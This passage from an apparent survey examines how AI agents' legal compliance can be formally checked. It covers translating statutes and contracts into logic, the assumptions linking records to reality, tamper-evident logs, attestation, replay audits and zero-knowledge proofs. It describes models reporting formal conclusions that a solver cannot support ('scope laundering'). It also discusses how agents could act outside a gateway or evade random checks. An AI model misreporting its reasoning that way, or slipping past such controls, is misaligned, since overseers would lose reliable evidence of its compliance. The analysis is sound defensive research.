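Supporters of formal methods can accept much of this criticism and still defend using proofs for settled rules only. They can leave open questions to a person or to a model chosen in advance. If a question is still undecided, the system can fail closed, meaning it blocks the action.

Some emails do not require an answer to the open question at all. Let $r$ stand for any reading of the undecided terms that a court might plausibly adopt. The shop could send an email only when it is lawful on every such reading:

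$$\text{Send} \iff \forall r\ \text{MaySend}(r)$$

A customer who has consented and not objected may receive the sleeping-bag offer whether or not the products are similar, as long as the email meets the other requirements. The program can prove this without a definition of "similar". For the woman who only bought a tent, the shop's lawyer still has to decide whether the products are similar.

The lawyer's answer then goes into a record with a name, a date and the reasons. The program can use that answer for every tent buyer, so the shop doesn't have to pay a lawyer to consider each email. If a court later disagrees, the shop can withdraw the answer and find every email that relied on it. The record also supplies some of the legal justification that Hildebrandt wants, because it contains a person's reasons as well as the program's steps.

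A language model could give the answer instead, like the appointed expert that rates hotels in Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract. Okamoto and colleagues' results suggest keeping this model separate from the agent selling sleeping bags. It could receive the law and descriptions of the two products but no sales targets or messages from managers. This would remove some sources of pressure, but the model could still misread the law and would then repeat the mistake for every customer.

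Failing closed suits marketing, where the harm from waiting is usually a lost sale. It works poorly when the law requires action, such as erasing someone's data, or when delay is dangerous, as with emergency access to medical records. Participants in Cambridge discussed the extreme case of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it.

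### Who decides what is settled

Legal theorists reply to this narrower proposal that deciding which rules are settled already takes legal judgement. Diver argues that any rule can be formalised, so the important questions are how people do it, who decides and whom it affects. Lawyers have never found a simple way to separate easy cases from hard ones. The meaning of a statute also depends on court decisions, constitutional rights and other laws, so a term that looks clear in one act may be uncertain because of another. A New Zealand government project on writing rules for machines recognised that some rules are unsuitable for this. One of its experiments covered only part of a single act, to keep the problem manageable, and Diver doubts that success on this scale shows much about the rest of the law.

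To apply the email rule, the shop sends questions about *Similar* to its lawyer but treats *Customer* as a plain fact, which its database records whenever someone places an order. Suppose a man orders a tent, gives his email address and cancels an hour later. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the shop obtained his address in the context of a sale. But nobody asks the lawyer, because the database already lists him as a customer, so the program finds a valid proof and sends the email. Failing closed does not prevent this, because the program blocks only the doubtful cases that somebody has programmed it to recognise.

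Diver also objects to letting the people who code the rules decide when a human should step in, because they then control both the interpretation and the exceptions to it. This is a serious concern when a government does it. A shop's employees, however, already decide every day which questions to take to a lawyer, usually without recording the decision. Writing the rule as code at least lets an outsider see that *Similar* goes to the lawyer and *Customer* does not.

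Law-following agents face the same difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues expect them to consult lawyers in hard cases, so they must be able to identify those cases. An agent may do this better than a database field, because it can read the cancelled order and detect something odd. The shop could combine the two approaches by using a language model to hold back emails that seem doubtful, while still requiring a proof for every email it sends. The model's mistakes could then lose the shop sales or waste its lawyer's time, but could never permit an email that the formal rule forbids. How much this would help depends on how often models detect doubtful cases, but the evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly measured how often models broke a rule.

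## How faithfully legal text can be translated into logic

A formal rule protects the shop's customers only if it means the same as Article 13. Writing such rules by hand is slow, so many plans for checking agents rely on autoformalization, in which a language model translates the legal text into logic.

Supporters of formal methods tend to think that better models and more testing can remove translation errors. Critics such as Hildebrandt and Diver reply that every translation picks one interpretation of the law, and better technique cannot settle whether that interpretation is right. Researchers can measure part of this disagreement by counting how often a translation gives a wrong answer and how often careful people translate the same text differently.

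### Code that compiles and states the wrong rule

A language model might translate the email rule into Lean like this:

```lean
def maySend (e : Email) : Bool :=
  e.identified &&
    (e.consent || (e.customer && e.similar && e.optOut))
```

The symbols `&&` and `||` mean "and" and "or". The code compiles, but the model has left out the customer's right to object. An agent could prove that it may email a tent buyer who has unsubscribed, and Lean would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the rule as written. Lean checks the code against its own grammar and types, not against the text of Article 13.

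Programmers have the same problem outside law. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) used 182 examples in which the specification did not match the English description of the program. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, verified all of them.

A translation is faithful if it gives the same answer as the law for every possible set of facts $f$:

$$\forall f\ \ \text{Rule}(f) = \text{Law}(f)$$

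A computer cannot directly check whether a logical rule matches the legal text it translates, because only the rule is in a form the computer can evaluate. Researchers therefore compare the rule with a substitute for the text, such as answers that experts have worked out, a second translation, or the opinion of a human or AI reader.

Heydari and Leowald write that their system would verify its translations of statutes rather than assume they are correct. But the verifier they describe checks properties such as whether every input produces a defined output and whether any rules conflict. The faulty Lean rule above would pass both checks. As evidence that translation is feasible, they cite a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the code had valid syntax. That figure does not measure how much of the code stated the right rule.

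### Tax forms in Lean

The best results so far come from US tax forms. Han and colleagues translated 26 federal and state forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. A language model uses the official instructions to write a separate function for each entry that needs a calculation. The system runs this code on completed returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and compares every entry. When an entry doesn't match, the model rewrites that function, for up to 20 rounds. The researchers then freeze the code and test it on returns that accountants prepared separately.

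With GPT-6, the finished program got every test return for the 2025 tax year completely right. When GPT-6 filled in the forms directly, it got 38% of returns right, or 66% with web search. Some entries depend on a chain of up to 30 calculations, and a model filling in the forms directly can make a mistake at any step, while a program does the calculations the same way every time.

The two figures are harder to compare than they look, because they come from different numbers of returns. The paper's abstract gives 51 test returns, which matches only its 2024 results. The 2025 scores for translated programs are all multiples of 2.5%, which points to 40 returns, while a score of 66% is possible with 50 returns but not with 40 or 51. If the 40 returns were among the 50, GPT-6 working directly got at most 33 of them right, or 82.5%, so the program would still be clearly better. But getting all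 40 right is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

Most of GPT-6's success came from the first translation. The table shows the share of 2025 returns that each model's program got completely right after one attempt, after general debugging of the whole program, and after Han and colleagues' entry-by-entry repair.

| Model | One attempt | General debugging | Entry-by-entry repair |
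|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Entry-by-entry repair greatly improved GPT-5.5's results but did worse than general debugging for three of the other models. For 2024, GPT-6's first attempt got all 51 returns right, but general debugging reduced that to 86.3%. GPT-5.5 got only 35.3% of the 2024 returns right even after entry-by-entry repair, mainly because it mistranslated the line that calculates the refund, which made every return with a refund wrong.

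A program can pass every test and still contain mistakes, and the test returns exercised only about 73% of the branches in the code. Han and colleagues therefore sampled 50 functions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written and compared them with reference versions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proved 43 of them equivalent in Lean and found inputs on which the other seven gave different answers. Six of the seven differences were mistakes by Opus. One was in the code for a Virginia form that gives an exemption to people aged 65 or over. The code looked for the spouse's date of birth under "SpouseDOB", but the label was "SpouseDOB:", with a colon, so the code compiled but never counted a spouse as old enough. The seventh difference was due to a mistake in the reference version, which gave widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000.

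Tax forms are also much easier to translate than statutes. The tax service has already interpreted the law, gathered the relevant rules in one place and rewritten them as steps for ordinary taxpayers. Forms carry less legal authority than statutes, and even a perfect translation of a form would copy any mistake the tax service made in it. The repair method needs completed examples with a known answer for every entry, and few areas of law have them.

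### Confidentiality agreements

Contracts leave much more unsaid. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) used passages from real confidentiality agreements, each paired with a statement about what the agreement requires or allows. The collection's original annotators had marked whether each passage supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They read the contracts as people normally do, filling in what the drafters evidently meant.

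Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 of the examples by a strict logical standard. A passage $P$ supports a statement $H$ only if $P \land \lnot H$ is impossible, and contradicts it only if $P \land H$ is impossible. In 89 examples, the original annotators had decided that the passage supported or contradicted the statement, but under the strict standard it did neither. The reverse was true in only 18 examples.

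In one example, the recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Strictly, this does not limit use to purposes stated in the agreement, because the parties might have settled the purpose in a phone call, but most readers would probably assume that it does. Another passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form" of its disclosure. Wang and colleagues decided that this does not strictly cover spoken information, because the reader has to assume that speech is a form of disclosure. Few lawyers would question that assumption, but someone must write it down before a solver can use it.

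The strict standard is not entirely clear either. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a passage supported a statement or left it open.

The researchers then had five language models translate the passages and statements into logic. They compared the answer each model reported for its formulas with the answer from running an SMT solver on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time when it reported the result itself and 74.5% when the solver computed it. The other four models also scored lower with the solver, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 64.2% to 45.3%, below the 48% that always answering "open" would have scored. Some of the drop came from code that would not run, but all of Claude's code eventually ran, so its formulas must have been less accurate than its informal judgement of the same text.

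Wang and colleagues call one cause "scope laundering", in which a model reports that the logic supports or contradicts a statement when the solver, given the same formulas, can neither prove nor disprove it. With the clause about the purpose of disclosure, for example, a model might translate both sentences correctly but include no formula linking that purpose to the purposes stated in the agreement. The solver could not settle the question without that link. The model's answer, which relies on a link assumed from the English text, would be that the statement follows, and it would be presented as the result of formal reasoning. The rate ranged from 15.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

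Scope laundering can be prevented simply by running the solver outside the model and ignoring the model's account of the result. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock already works this way, because it checks every proof itself. Invented assumptions are harder to deal with. One passage required a party to return materials on request, but the model's translation added permissions and continuing duties. A solver treats such additions as facts, so even when it runs properly, its conclusion may follow from the translation but not from the actual contract.

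Translators therefore have to make a legal judgement about which assumptions to add and which to leave out. Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle an open question, then asking a lawyer whether they hold. For the sleeping-bag email, the only assumption would be that sleeping bags are similar to tents. The lawyer would only have to judge whether that is true, without reading the formulas.

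### Which GDPR rules go wrong

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) studied the further difficulties that statutes raise, taking the GDPR one article at a time. One AI agent invented a situation, translated the relevant article into a rule with conditions and exceptions, and listed the facts. Four other agents scored the result for realism, form, logic and law. About 400 examples passed. Human reviewers chose 120 of the clearest, sorted them into good and bad translations, and gave them to a legal expert for a second check.

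The agents did well with rules that apply when a definite list of conditions is met. Article 20 lets people take their data to a competing service if they ask for it, the data concerns them, the company processes it automatically, and the processing rests on consent or a contract. In one case, a fitness app refused to send a customer's data to a rival. The translated rule correctly gave her this right, whatever the company's reason for refusing.

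Four kinds of rule caused trouble:

- **Absolute rights.** The agents tended to weigh interests against each other where the law does not allow it. People can always object to direct marketing, for example, so a translation that let a shop's commercial interest outweigh an objection would be wrong.
- **Narrow exceptions.** The agents applied them too widely.
- **Breaches by omission.** The agents often failed to record that something required had not happened.
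- **Procedural steps.** In one translation, data counted as a person's own only once she had proved her identity. A company may need to check who is asking, but the data is hers either way.

One failure involves a manufacturer that hires a medical provider to examine its machine operators. The GDPR allows health professionals to process detailed health data for this purpose. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for the workers' anxiety scores and medication details. The translation treated the whole health programme as a single activity, so it extended the provider's permission to the employer, and the software approved the transfer. The logic was consistent but misstated the law, which requires a separate justification for each organisation and purpose.

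In a case similar to the camping shop's, a customer of an online pharmacy ordered an inhaler and left the box for marketing emails unticked. The drafting agent nevertheless listed as facts that the marketing was necessary for the pharmacy's legitimate interests and that her rights did not outweigh those interests. These are the legal conclusions the rule was supposed to test, but the four checking agents accepted them.

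Because the reviewers picked clear examples, the study cannot show how often such errors would occur in practice. The six annotators each judged different examples, so there is no measure of their agreement. But AI checkers missed these errors even though their instructions included checking legal correctness, which is a reason not to rely on a second model's approval alone.

### Translating there and back

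Round-trip checking looks for translation errors without knowing the right answer. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model translates a legal rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. The model does each step with no memory of the earlier ones. An SMT solver then looks for facts on which the two formulas give different answers. If there are none, the formulas are equivalent.

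The test covered 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. At first the two formulas agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the legal code and the model. When they disagreed, a model tried to identify the faulty step and redo it. The best combination used GPT-5.2 to translate and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the faults, and raised agreement to 90.7% for traffic rules and 94.7% for wildlife rules. The rules whose translations no method could repair often contained exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depended on another fact.

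The two formulas can match even when both misstate the law. Suppose the model translates Article 13 and leaves out the right to object. The English version of its formula will also omit that right, and so will the second formula. The two will then match, and the rule will pass. Repair may also increase agreement without correcting such an omission, since it stops as soon as the formulas match.

A small human check suggests that formulas that pass are still somewhat more likely to be right. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that passed had a detail wrong, compared with three of the 11 that failed, and none was badly wrong. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate. Most of the rules that failed in this sample had a good first formula, and the mistake often came in a later step.

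Amster and colleagues avoid the blind spot by using two models. One describes the formula in plain English without having seen the requirement, so it cannot repeat what it expects to find. The other compares that description with the requirement. In tests on programs and mathematical statements, the method correctly classified 88% to 93% of examples, averaging the rates for faithful and unfaithful ones. That was four to six percentage points better than giving a single model both the requirement and the formula, with the same guidance. The advantage almost disappeared when the judging model was very strong.

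The tests did not include law, but the method would suit it because a lawyer could make the comparison. Errors like the reversed inequality sign in Merigoux and colleagues' test of law students would be much easier to see in a plain description such as "the exemption applies to people who lived there for less than two years."

### How much newer models help

The faithfulness of a translation is easier to measure in mathematics than in law, because mathematical terms have agreed definitions. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges gave it at least nine out of ten. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and test its own code, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements,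 but translations that also passed the judges for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed real errors in 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges.

One of these concerned a set of matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each member. Such a set must contain the identity matrix. But the agent used the definition of inverse in Lean's library, which was wrong here because it assigns zero as the inverse of a matrix that has none. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the formal conditions without containing the identity.

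Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of these additional translations failed the test of whether they kept the original meaning. A model that keeps editing until the code compiles may change what the code means.

Newer models did far better. A GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83.3% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced in a single attempt without tools, compared with 20.7% for GPT-5.2 under the same conditions. A review by two AI models classified only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations as real mistakes and attributed most of the other rejections to errors by the judge. The review probably missed a few mistakes, and it did not cover the translations that the judge had accepted, but the improvement is too large for such mistakes to explain.

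The results for contracts and Texas statutes come from older models, so their error rates are probably out of date. GPT-6's success with tax forms suggests that the improvement extends beyond mathematics. Better models should make fewer slips such as a missing objection or a misspelt label. They may not be able to solve the problem of unstated assumptions, because they still have to choose between readings when the text supports more than one.

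### Three people, one statute

People who know the formal language well also translate the same law differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) summarises an experiment by Witt and colleagues in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in a logic with duties, permissions and rules that give way to exceptions.

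The coders first encoded the provisions separately. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. They then agreed on a list of terms and encoded the provisions again, still separately. This time between 10% and 30% of the rules matched exactly, and between 26% and 53% matched in meaning. Much of the original difference therefore came from vocabulary, but a great deal remained after the coders agreed on terms.

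If three experts encode the same legal text in three different ways, a language model whose encoding differs from one of theirs has not necessarily made a mistake. This makes it hard to score models against a single correct translation. Critics can also fairly point out that a company that hires one expert to encode a law gets one person's reading, and nothing in the code shows that another expert would have written something else.

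Low agreement between rules does not show how often the coders would have disagreed about a case, however. Two programs can look completely different and give the same answers. The one-line formula for Article 13 and the final version built from defaults and exceptions share almost no structure. Leaving aside the requirement to identify the sender, they still differ only about people who have both consented and objected. An SMT solver can find such a person automatically by looking for facts on which two encodings give different answers:

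$$\exists f\ \ \text{Rule}_1(f) \neq \text{Rule}_2(f)$$

A lawyer could then say which encoding is right, without having to compare the two programs line by line.

### Testing encodings on decided cases

The studies above compare translations with accountants' returns, annotators' labels, experts' opinions or other translations. To test whether a translation matches the law as courts apply it, several teams could encode the same statute separately, some using lawyers and others language models, then run every encoding on the facts of decided cases and compare the results with the courts' decisions. Other people would need to extract those facts from the judgments without having seen the encodings, and preferably without knowing who won. Otherwise they might describe the facts in whatever way produced the court's answer.

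If the encodings agreed with one another and with the courts on nearly every case, this would be strong evidence that machines can apply the statute reliably. If they agreed with one another but not with the courts, either the teams would have made the same mistake or the courts would have read the statute in a way that can't be inferred from its text. Round-trip checking cannot detect either problem.

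Where the encodings disagreed, a solver could find the simplest set of facts on which they give different results, and independent lawyers could decide whether one team had made an error or the law was unsettled. The proportion of errors to unsettled questions matters most for the dispute between supporters and critics. If nearly all the differences were errors, better models and more checking could remove them, as supporters expect, but if many were open questions, any single encoding would hide choices that belong to a court.

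People seldom go to court over clear rules, so decided cases are harder than average, and a test that used only them would make encodings look worse than they are in everyday use. The test should therefore also include routine cases on which lawyers agree. Some of the judgments should date from after the models' training, because a model trained on a decision can reproduce its outcome without translating the statute correctly.

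## Whether a checked proof matches what happened

Even if Article 13 is translated perfectly, an email can still be unlawful because the shop's records may be wrong. For example, Ana may have phoned this morning to ask the shop to stop emailing her, but her record still shows consent and no objection because the employee who took the call hasn't updated it.

Sceptics conclude that verification only moves the hard part of compliance to showing that the records match what happened. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that this needs a separate argument, and they set out in detail what that argument must contain.

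### Six assumptions behind one guarantee

To extend the commitment theorem for proof-carrying contracts from records to the world, Ciliberto and colleagues write $w$ for the actual situation in the world, such as money charged and messages delivered, and $s$ for the state that the software reasons about. The relation $\rho(w,s)$ means that $s$ is a valid description of $w$. A description may be cautious: "at most €900 spent" is valid if the hotel has charged €850. $\text{Safe}(w)$ is the protection the parties want. They prove that *Safe* holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, under six assumptions:

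| Assumption | What must be true | How it could fail at the camping shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | Every statement whose proof the checker accepts is true | A bug in the checker lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | The model of each tool includes every change that can occur while the tool runs | The model leaves out objections that arrive while a batch of emails is going out |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts in a state that meets its clauses, and the control routine preserves them | The contract starts with emails already queued for people who have objected |
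| Execution integrity | The software runs exactly the call whose proof it checked, at most once and before the proof expires | Someone changes the recipient after the check |
| Fidelity | The state describes the world at the start and continues to do so | An employee does not record Ana's call |
| Adequacy | If the state describes the world and meets the clauses, the world is safe | The clauses do not mention objections |

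Fidelity and adequacy connect the records to the world. Leaving aside the start of the contract, they are:

$$\rho(w,s) \land \text{Step}(w,s,w',s') \rightarrow \rho(w',s')$$

$$\rho(w,s) \land C(s) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(w)$$

*Step* means that the world and the state can change from $w$ and $s$ to $w'$ and $s'$ while a tool runs, including through other people's actions. $C$ again stands for the contract's clauses. If the state describes the world at the start and every step preserves this match, the state always describes the world. The commitment theorem shows that the state always meets the clauses, and adequacy then implies that the world is safe.

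An agent with its own webmail account could affect the world without changing the state. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add a condition, isolation, which requires that the agent can act only through the Airlock. Under this condition, an argument about a tool holds for every agent that uses that tool.

### The payment ledger

The paper works through these conditions for a ledger that keeps spending within a budget $B$. The agent pays with instructions that have a spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. For card $j$, let $r_j$ be the amount reserved in the ledger, $u_j$ the limit on the card and $a_j$ the amount that merchants have charged to it. The ledger describes the world if, for every card,

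$$a_j \leq u_j \leq r_j$$

The clause is that total reservations stay within the budget, $\sum_j r_j \leq B$. The protection is that total charges stay within the budget, $\sum_j a_j \leq B$. The clause is adequate because no charge exceeds its reservation, so total charges cannot exceed total reservations.

Fidelity takes more work. Suppose the family's agent has €2,000 to spend and books a room for €900. The payment routine reserves €900 in the ledger before it requests a card from the payment provider, because the hotel may charge the card before any confirmation reaches the Airlock. If the routine waited for receipts before updating the ledger, the agent could book three such rooms before the first charge appeared and commit the family to €2,700.

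The routine never removes or reduces a reservation, even if a request times out, because the provider may have issued the card anyway. When it retries a request, it reuses the identifier so that the provider does not issue a second card.

The argument now depends on two conditions. The first is that only the Airlock's routines can request cards, and that they reserve the money before doing so. Programmers can prove the order from the code, but the Airlock also has to keep the account credentials away from everyone else. The second is that the provider refuses charges above a card's limit, including fees. No proof about the Airlock can establish this. If the provider allows charges to exceed the limit by 5%, the ledger must reserve €945 for the room. If nobody knows about the 5%, the family can overspend even though every proof is valid.

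### Why consent is harder than money

The ledger works because the Airlock holds the credentials, so no money can move before the ledger accounts for it. The shop has no such control over its customers' wishes. Ana can object by telephone, by letter or in the shop, which makes her record false even though nobody has changed it. Ciliberto and colleagues describe the same problem with hotel bookings, where a cancellation can make the record of a held room false without changing it.

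The shop can choose what a consent record means, but a choice that makes fidelity easier makes adequacy harder. If the record means "someone ticked the box beside this address on 3 March", ordinary software can keep it accurate, but it doesn't show that Ana consented. Her brother may have typed in her address, or the box may have already been ticked when the form appeared. If the record means "Ana gave valid consent", adequacy is much easier to show, but to keep the record accurate the shop must know who filled in the form and whether that person understood it. A confirmation link sent to Ana's address would catch her brother's entry, but it would not fix a misleading form.

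A time limit helps with objections made by telephone. If employees enter every objection within a day, the software can guarantee that nobody receives marketing more than a day after objecting. It cannot guarantee anything stronger, because no check of the records can detect a call that nobody has entered. The guarantee fails if an employee misses the deadline, and the shop's lawyer would need to judge whether a day's delay is legal.

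When people send objections by email, an empty inbox shows that none are waiting only if the mail service keeps every message until someone has dealt with it. If a spam filter deletes an unsubscribe request, the software can read the inbox correctly and still miss the objection. Authenticating a message also does not make its contents true. A hotel's booking system can send a genuine confirmation for a room that the hotel later gives to someone else.

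### Bugs at the edge of verified code

Software with machine-checked proofs can still fail in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems, each designed to run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were at the interface between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions.

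The 16 bugs were in software that people had proved correct, but the false assumptions behind them concerned only a small part of the code that the proofs took on trust. A testing tool aimed at that part could detect 13 of the bugs automatically. Other projects have similar gaps that people can inspect. For example, seL4's proofs assume that the hardware works. Amazon's engineers look for one such gap in Cedar by giving its proved model and its working version the same requests and comparing the answers.

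### A record that the check ran

A customer or regulator cannot see inside the shop's systems, so the shop could claim to check every email without doing so. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a record that would let outsiders verify such a claim. The design splits an agent system into separate parts. A planner, usually a language model, proposes an action. A gateway allows or refuses it and signs the decision. An effector carries out permitted actions and is the only part with the credentials to do so. A recorder signs an entry for each event before the effector changes anything.

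Each entry contains a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same code. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

A program called the validator checks that the agent's authority was in force, that the gateway approved every action, and that nothing changed after a refusal. It also checks that nobody has altered the entries, and that they match the saved information needed to replay the task. If everything passes, the system can issue a signed certificate. Assuming that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder, Rhodes and Kang bound the chance that an attacker gets a record accepted although one of the guarantees is false:

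$$P(\text{false record accepted}) \leq P(\text{forgery}) + \epsilon_{\text{tc}} + \epsilon_{\text{dep}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}$$

$P(\text{forgery})$ is the chance of breaking the signatures or hashes, which is negligible with sound cryptography. The other terms are the chances that an action is missing from the record ($\epsilon_{\text{tc}}$), that the agent used an undeclared input ($\epsilon_{\text{dep}}$), and that the recorder's clock went wrong ($\epsilon_{\text{clock}}$). The paper does not estimate them. They depend on how well a company runs its systems, so stronger cryptography would not reduce them.

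Rhodes and Kang built a prototype on a single computer, where it added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task. In 10,000 trials for each kind of attack, it rejected every altered record and every recorded action that had bypassed the gateway. They acknowledge that the design guarantees these rejections. The trials did not cover the more worrying kind of bypass, in which an action leaves no record for the validator to reject. Rhodes and Kang have yet to test the prototype on several computers or test replaying records after 30 days in storage.

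Like any proof of compliance, a certificate is only as good as the rules it is based on, and a signature is not evidence of human review. IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft proposal for signed receipts, states that a signed receipt is evidence of a machine's authority but does not show that a person looked at each action.

### Attestation and replay

Outsiders who rely on the shop's signed log have to trust whoever holds the signing keys. In *Computational Jurisprudence*, an article posted in July 2026, Vladimir Stantchev proposes three tiers of evidence that an agent complied: attested, optimistic and zero-knowledge.

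To produce attested evidence, a processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the operator cannot extract. An outsider can compare the hash with that of the approved checker. The parties to a proof-carrying contract inspect the Airlock in this way before they sign. The hash identifies the program but does not show whether the data it receives is true. Zhou adds that an attested agent may still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review by the technology company noze, attestation for the H100 AI chip is available now but does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

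Optimistic systems generally accept a result unless someone challenges it, and repeating the computation can settle the challenge. A rule check is easy to repeat because the same facts always give the same answer, but repeating a language model's work is less reliable because the same input can give different outputs. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistently they reproduced their own outputs. The least consistent models are a problem in the middle of a chain of agents, because if nobody can verify one agent, nobody can verify the agents after it end to end.

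Replay offers statistical assurance instead of proof. If an agent's behaviour deviates from its declared model in a share $\epsilon$ of runs, it passes $n$ random checks with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. After $n$ passes, someone who accepts a risk $\alpha$ of being wrong can conclude that

$$\epsilon \leq 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With 100 passes and a 5% risk, the limit is about 3%. The agent must not be able to tell in advance which runs someone will check.

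### Proofs that hide the facts

Proving compliance can require people to reveal too much. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of loan applicants who must expose personal information to show they qualify. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. EU rules for digital identity wallets already encourage this approach. A wallet could, for example, confirm that someone is over 18 without giving their date of birth. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents attach such proofs to their actions, as a compact version of proof-carrying code that can also keep data private.

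Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a $10 million cap without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. The agent first publishes a commitment to the amount $v$:

$$K = vG + rH$$

$G$ and $H$ are public values, and $r$ is a random number that hides $v$. Once the agent has published $K$, it cannot switch to a different amount without solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Anyone can then compute

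$$\text{cap} \cdot G - K = (\text{cap} - v)G - rH$$

which is a commitment to the unused part of the cap. The agent proves that $v$ and $\text{cap} - v$ both lie between 0 and $2^{32}$, counting in cents. If the order exceeded the cap, $\text{cap} - v$ would be negative. This arithmetic wraps round like a clock, so a negative number would appear as an enormous one, far outside the range, and the agent could not prove the statement.

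Each of these range proofs takes about 6 milliseconds to produce and 1 millisecond to check. A proof is valid only for the order and request it was made for, so an agent cannot reuse it for another. Proving a language model's computation is far slower. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore practical for checking a precise rule, but not yet for checking an agent's reasoning.

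The proof covers only the number the agent committed to. If the agent commits to $5 million for an order worth $12 million, the proof will still be valid. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and proposes to narrow it by having attested hardware read the amount. The attestation and the proof would each include a hash tied to the other, so nobody could combine an honest attestation with a different proof. The approved program would also need its own encrypted connection to the firm's records. Otherwise, whoever ran the computer could give it false figures.

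The trading system and its proofs are real, but Gopalakrishna tested the attestation only with a simulated authority, which provides no security. An early version also had a bug similar to those Fonseca and colleagues found. One component always used attestation, while another used it only under certain settings, so valid proofs failed under all other settings. The unit tests missed the bug, and only a run of the whole system exposed it. Even with secure hardware, an approved program that read Ana's consent record would correctly report what the record said, although her telephone call had made that entry false.

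*Computational Jurisprudence* is further from a working system. It proposes sealed delegation chains, which are meant to protect the privacy of agents that pass authority to one another while letting an adjudicator establish who was responsible. In the later journal version, Stantchev reports tests of three components, with five runs each on two platforms. The components check capabilities locally instead of through a central server, enforce limits on payments made through the x402 protocol, and revoke authority. The tests do not cover the sealed chains. Stantchev describes the article as a survey, a conceptual architecture and a partial evaluation, "not a fully implemented system".

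### Whether the problem has only moved

Suppose Ana takes the shop to court. The shop could present an attestation of the approved checker, an unbroken log and a zero-knowledge proof, all genuine, and still have emailed her after she objected. A sceptic would say that none of this technology addresses whether the proof matches what happened, and that it may make people less likely to ask. The six assumptions also amount to more than six conditions, because coverage and fidelity have to hold for every tool and for everything outsiders might do.

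Ciliberto and colleagues reply, in effect, that the difficulty now lies where people can inspect it. They want the parties to split each assumption into specific conditions and record how they will handle each one. The parties can prove a condition, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk through testing or monitoring, or accept the risk. For the payment ledger, programmers can prove that the software reserves money before requesting a card, and the provider can take responsibility for enforcing the limit. If the provider changes its rules, people can use the record to find which contracts need review.

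This reply is convincing for payments, where the software controls the money and only a few checkable conditions are left to trust. It is much weaker for consent, because no component controls the relevant facts, which arise in conversations and on other people's computers. Writing the assumptions down at least shows the shop what to investigate, but the shop still has to do that through ordinary auditing.

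The formula for replay checks also applies to such an audit. If the shop contacted 300 randomly chosen people with consent on record and found every consent valid, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its consent records were wrong. On a list of 10,000 people, the agent could still send up to about 100 unlawful emails in each campaign.

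## Whether proof of compliance makes anyone answerable

Suppose Ana receives one of those hundred unlawful emails. A checker that stopped thousands of others doesn't help her. She may want an explanation, a ruling that the shop broke the law, or compensation. Preventing breaches and answering for them are different goals, and a company can do well at either without the other. For example, a shop with an excellent checker might have nobody who replies to complaints.

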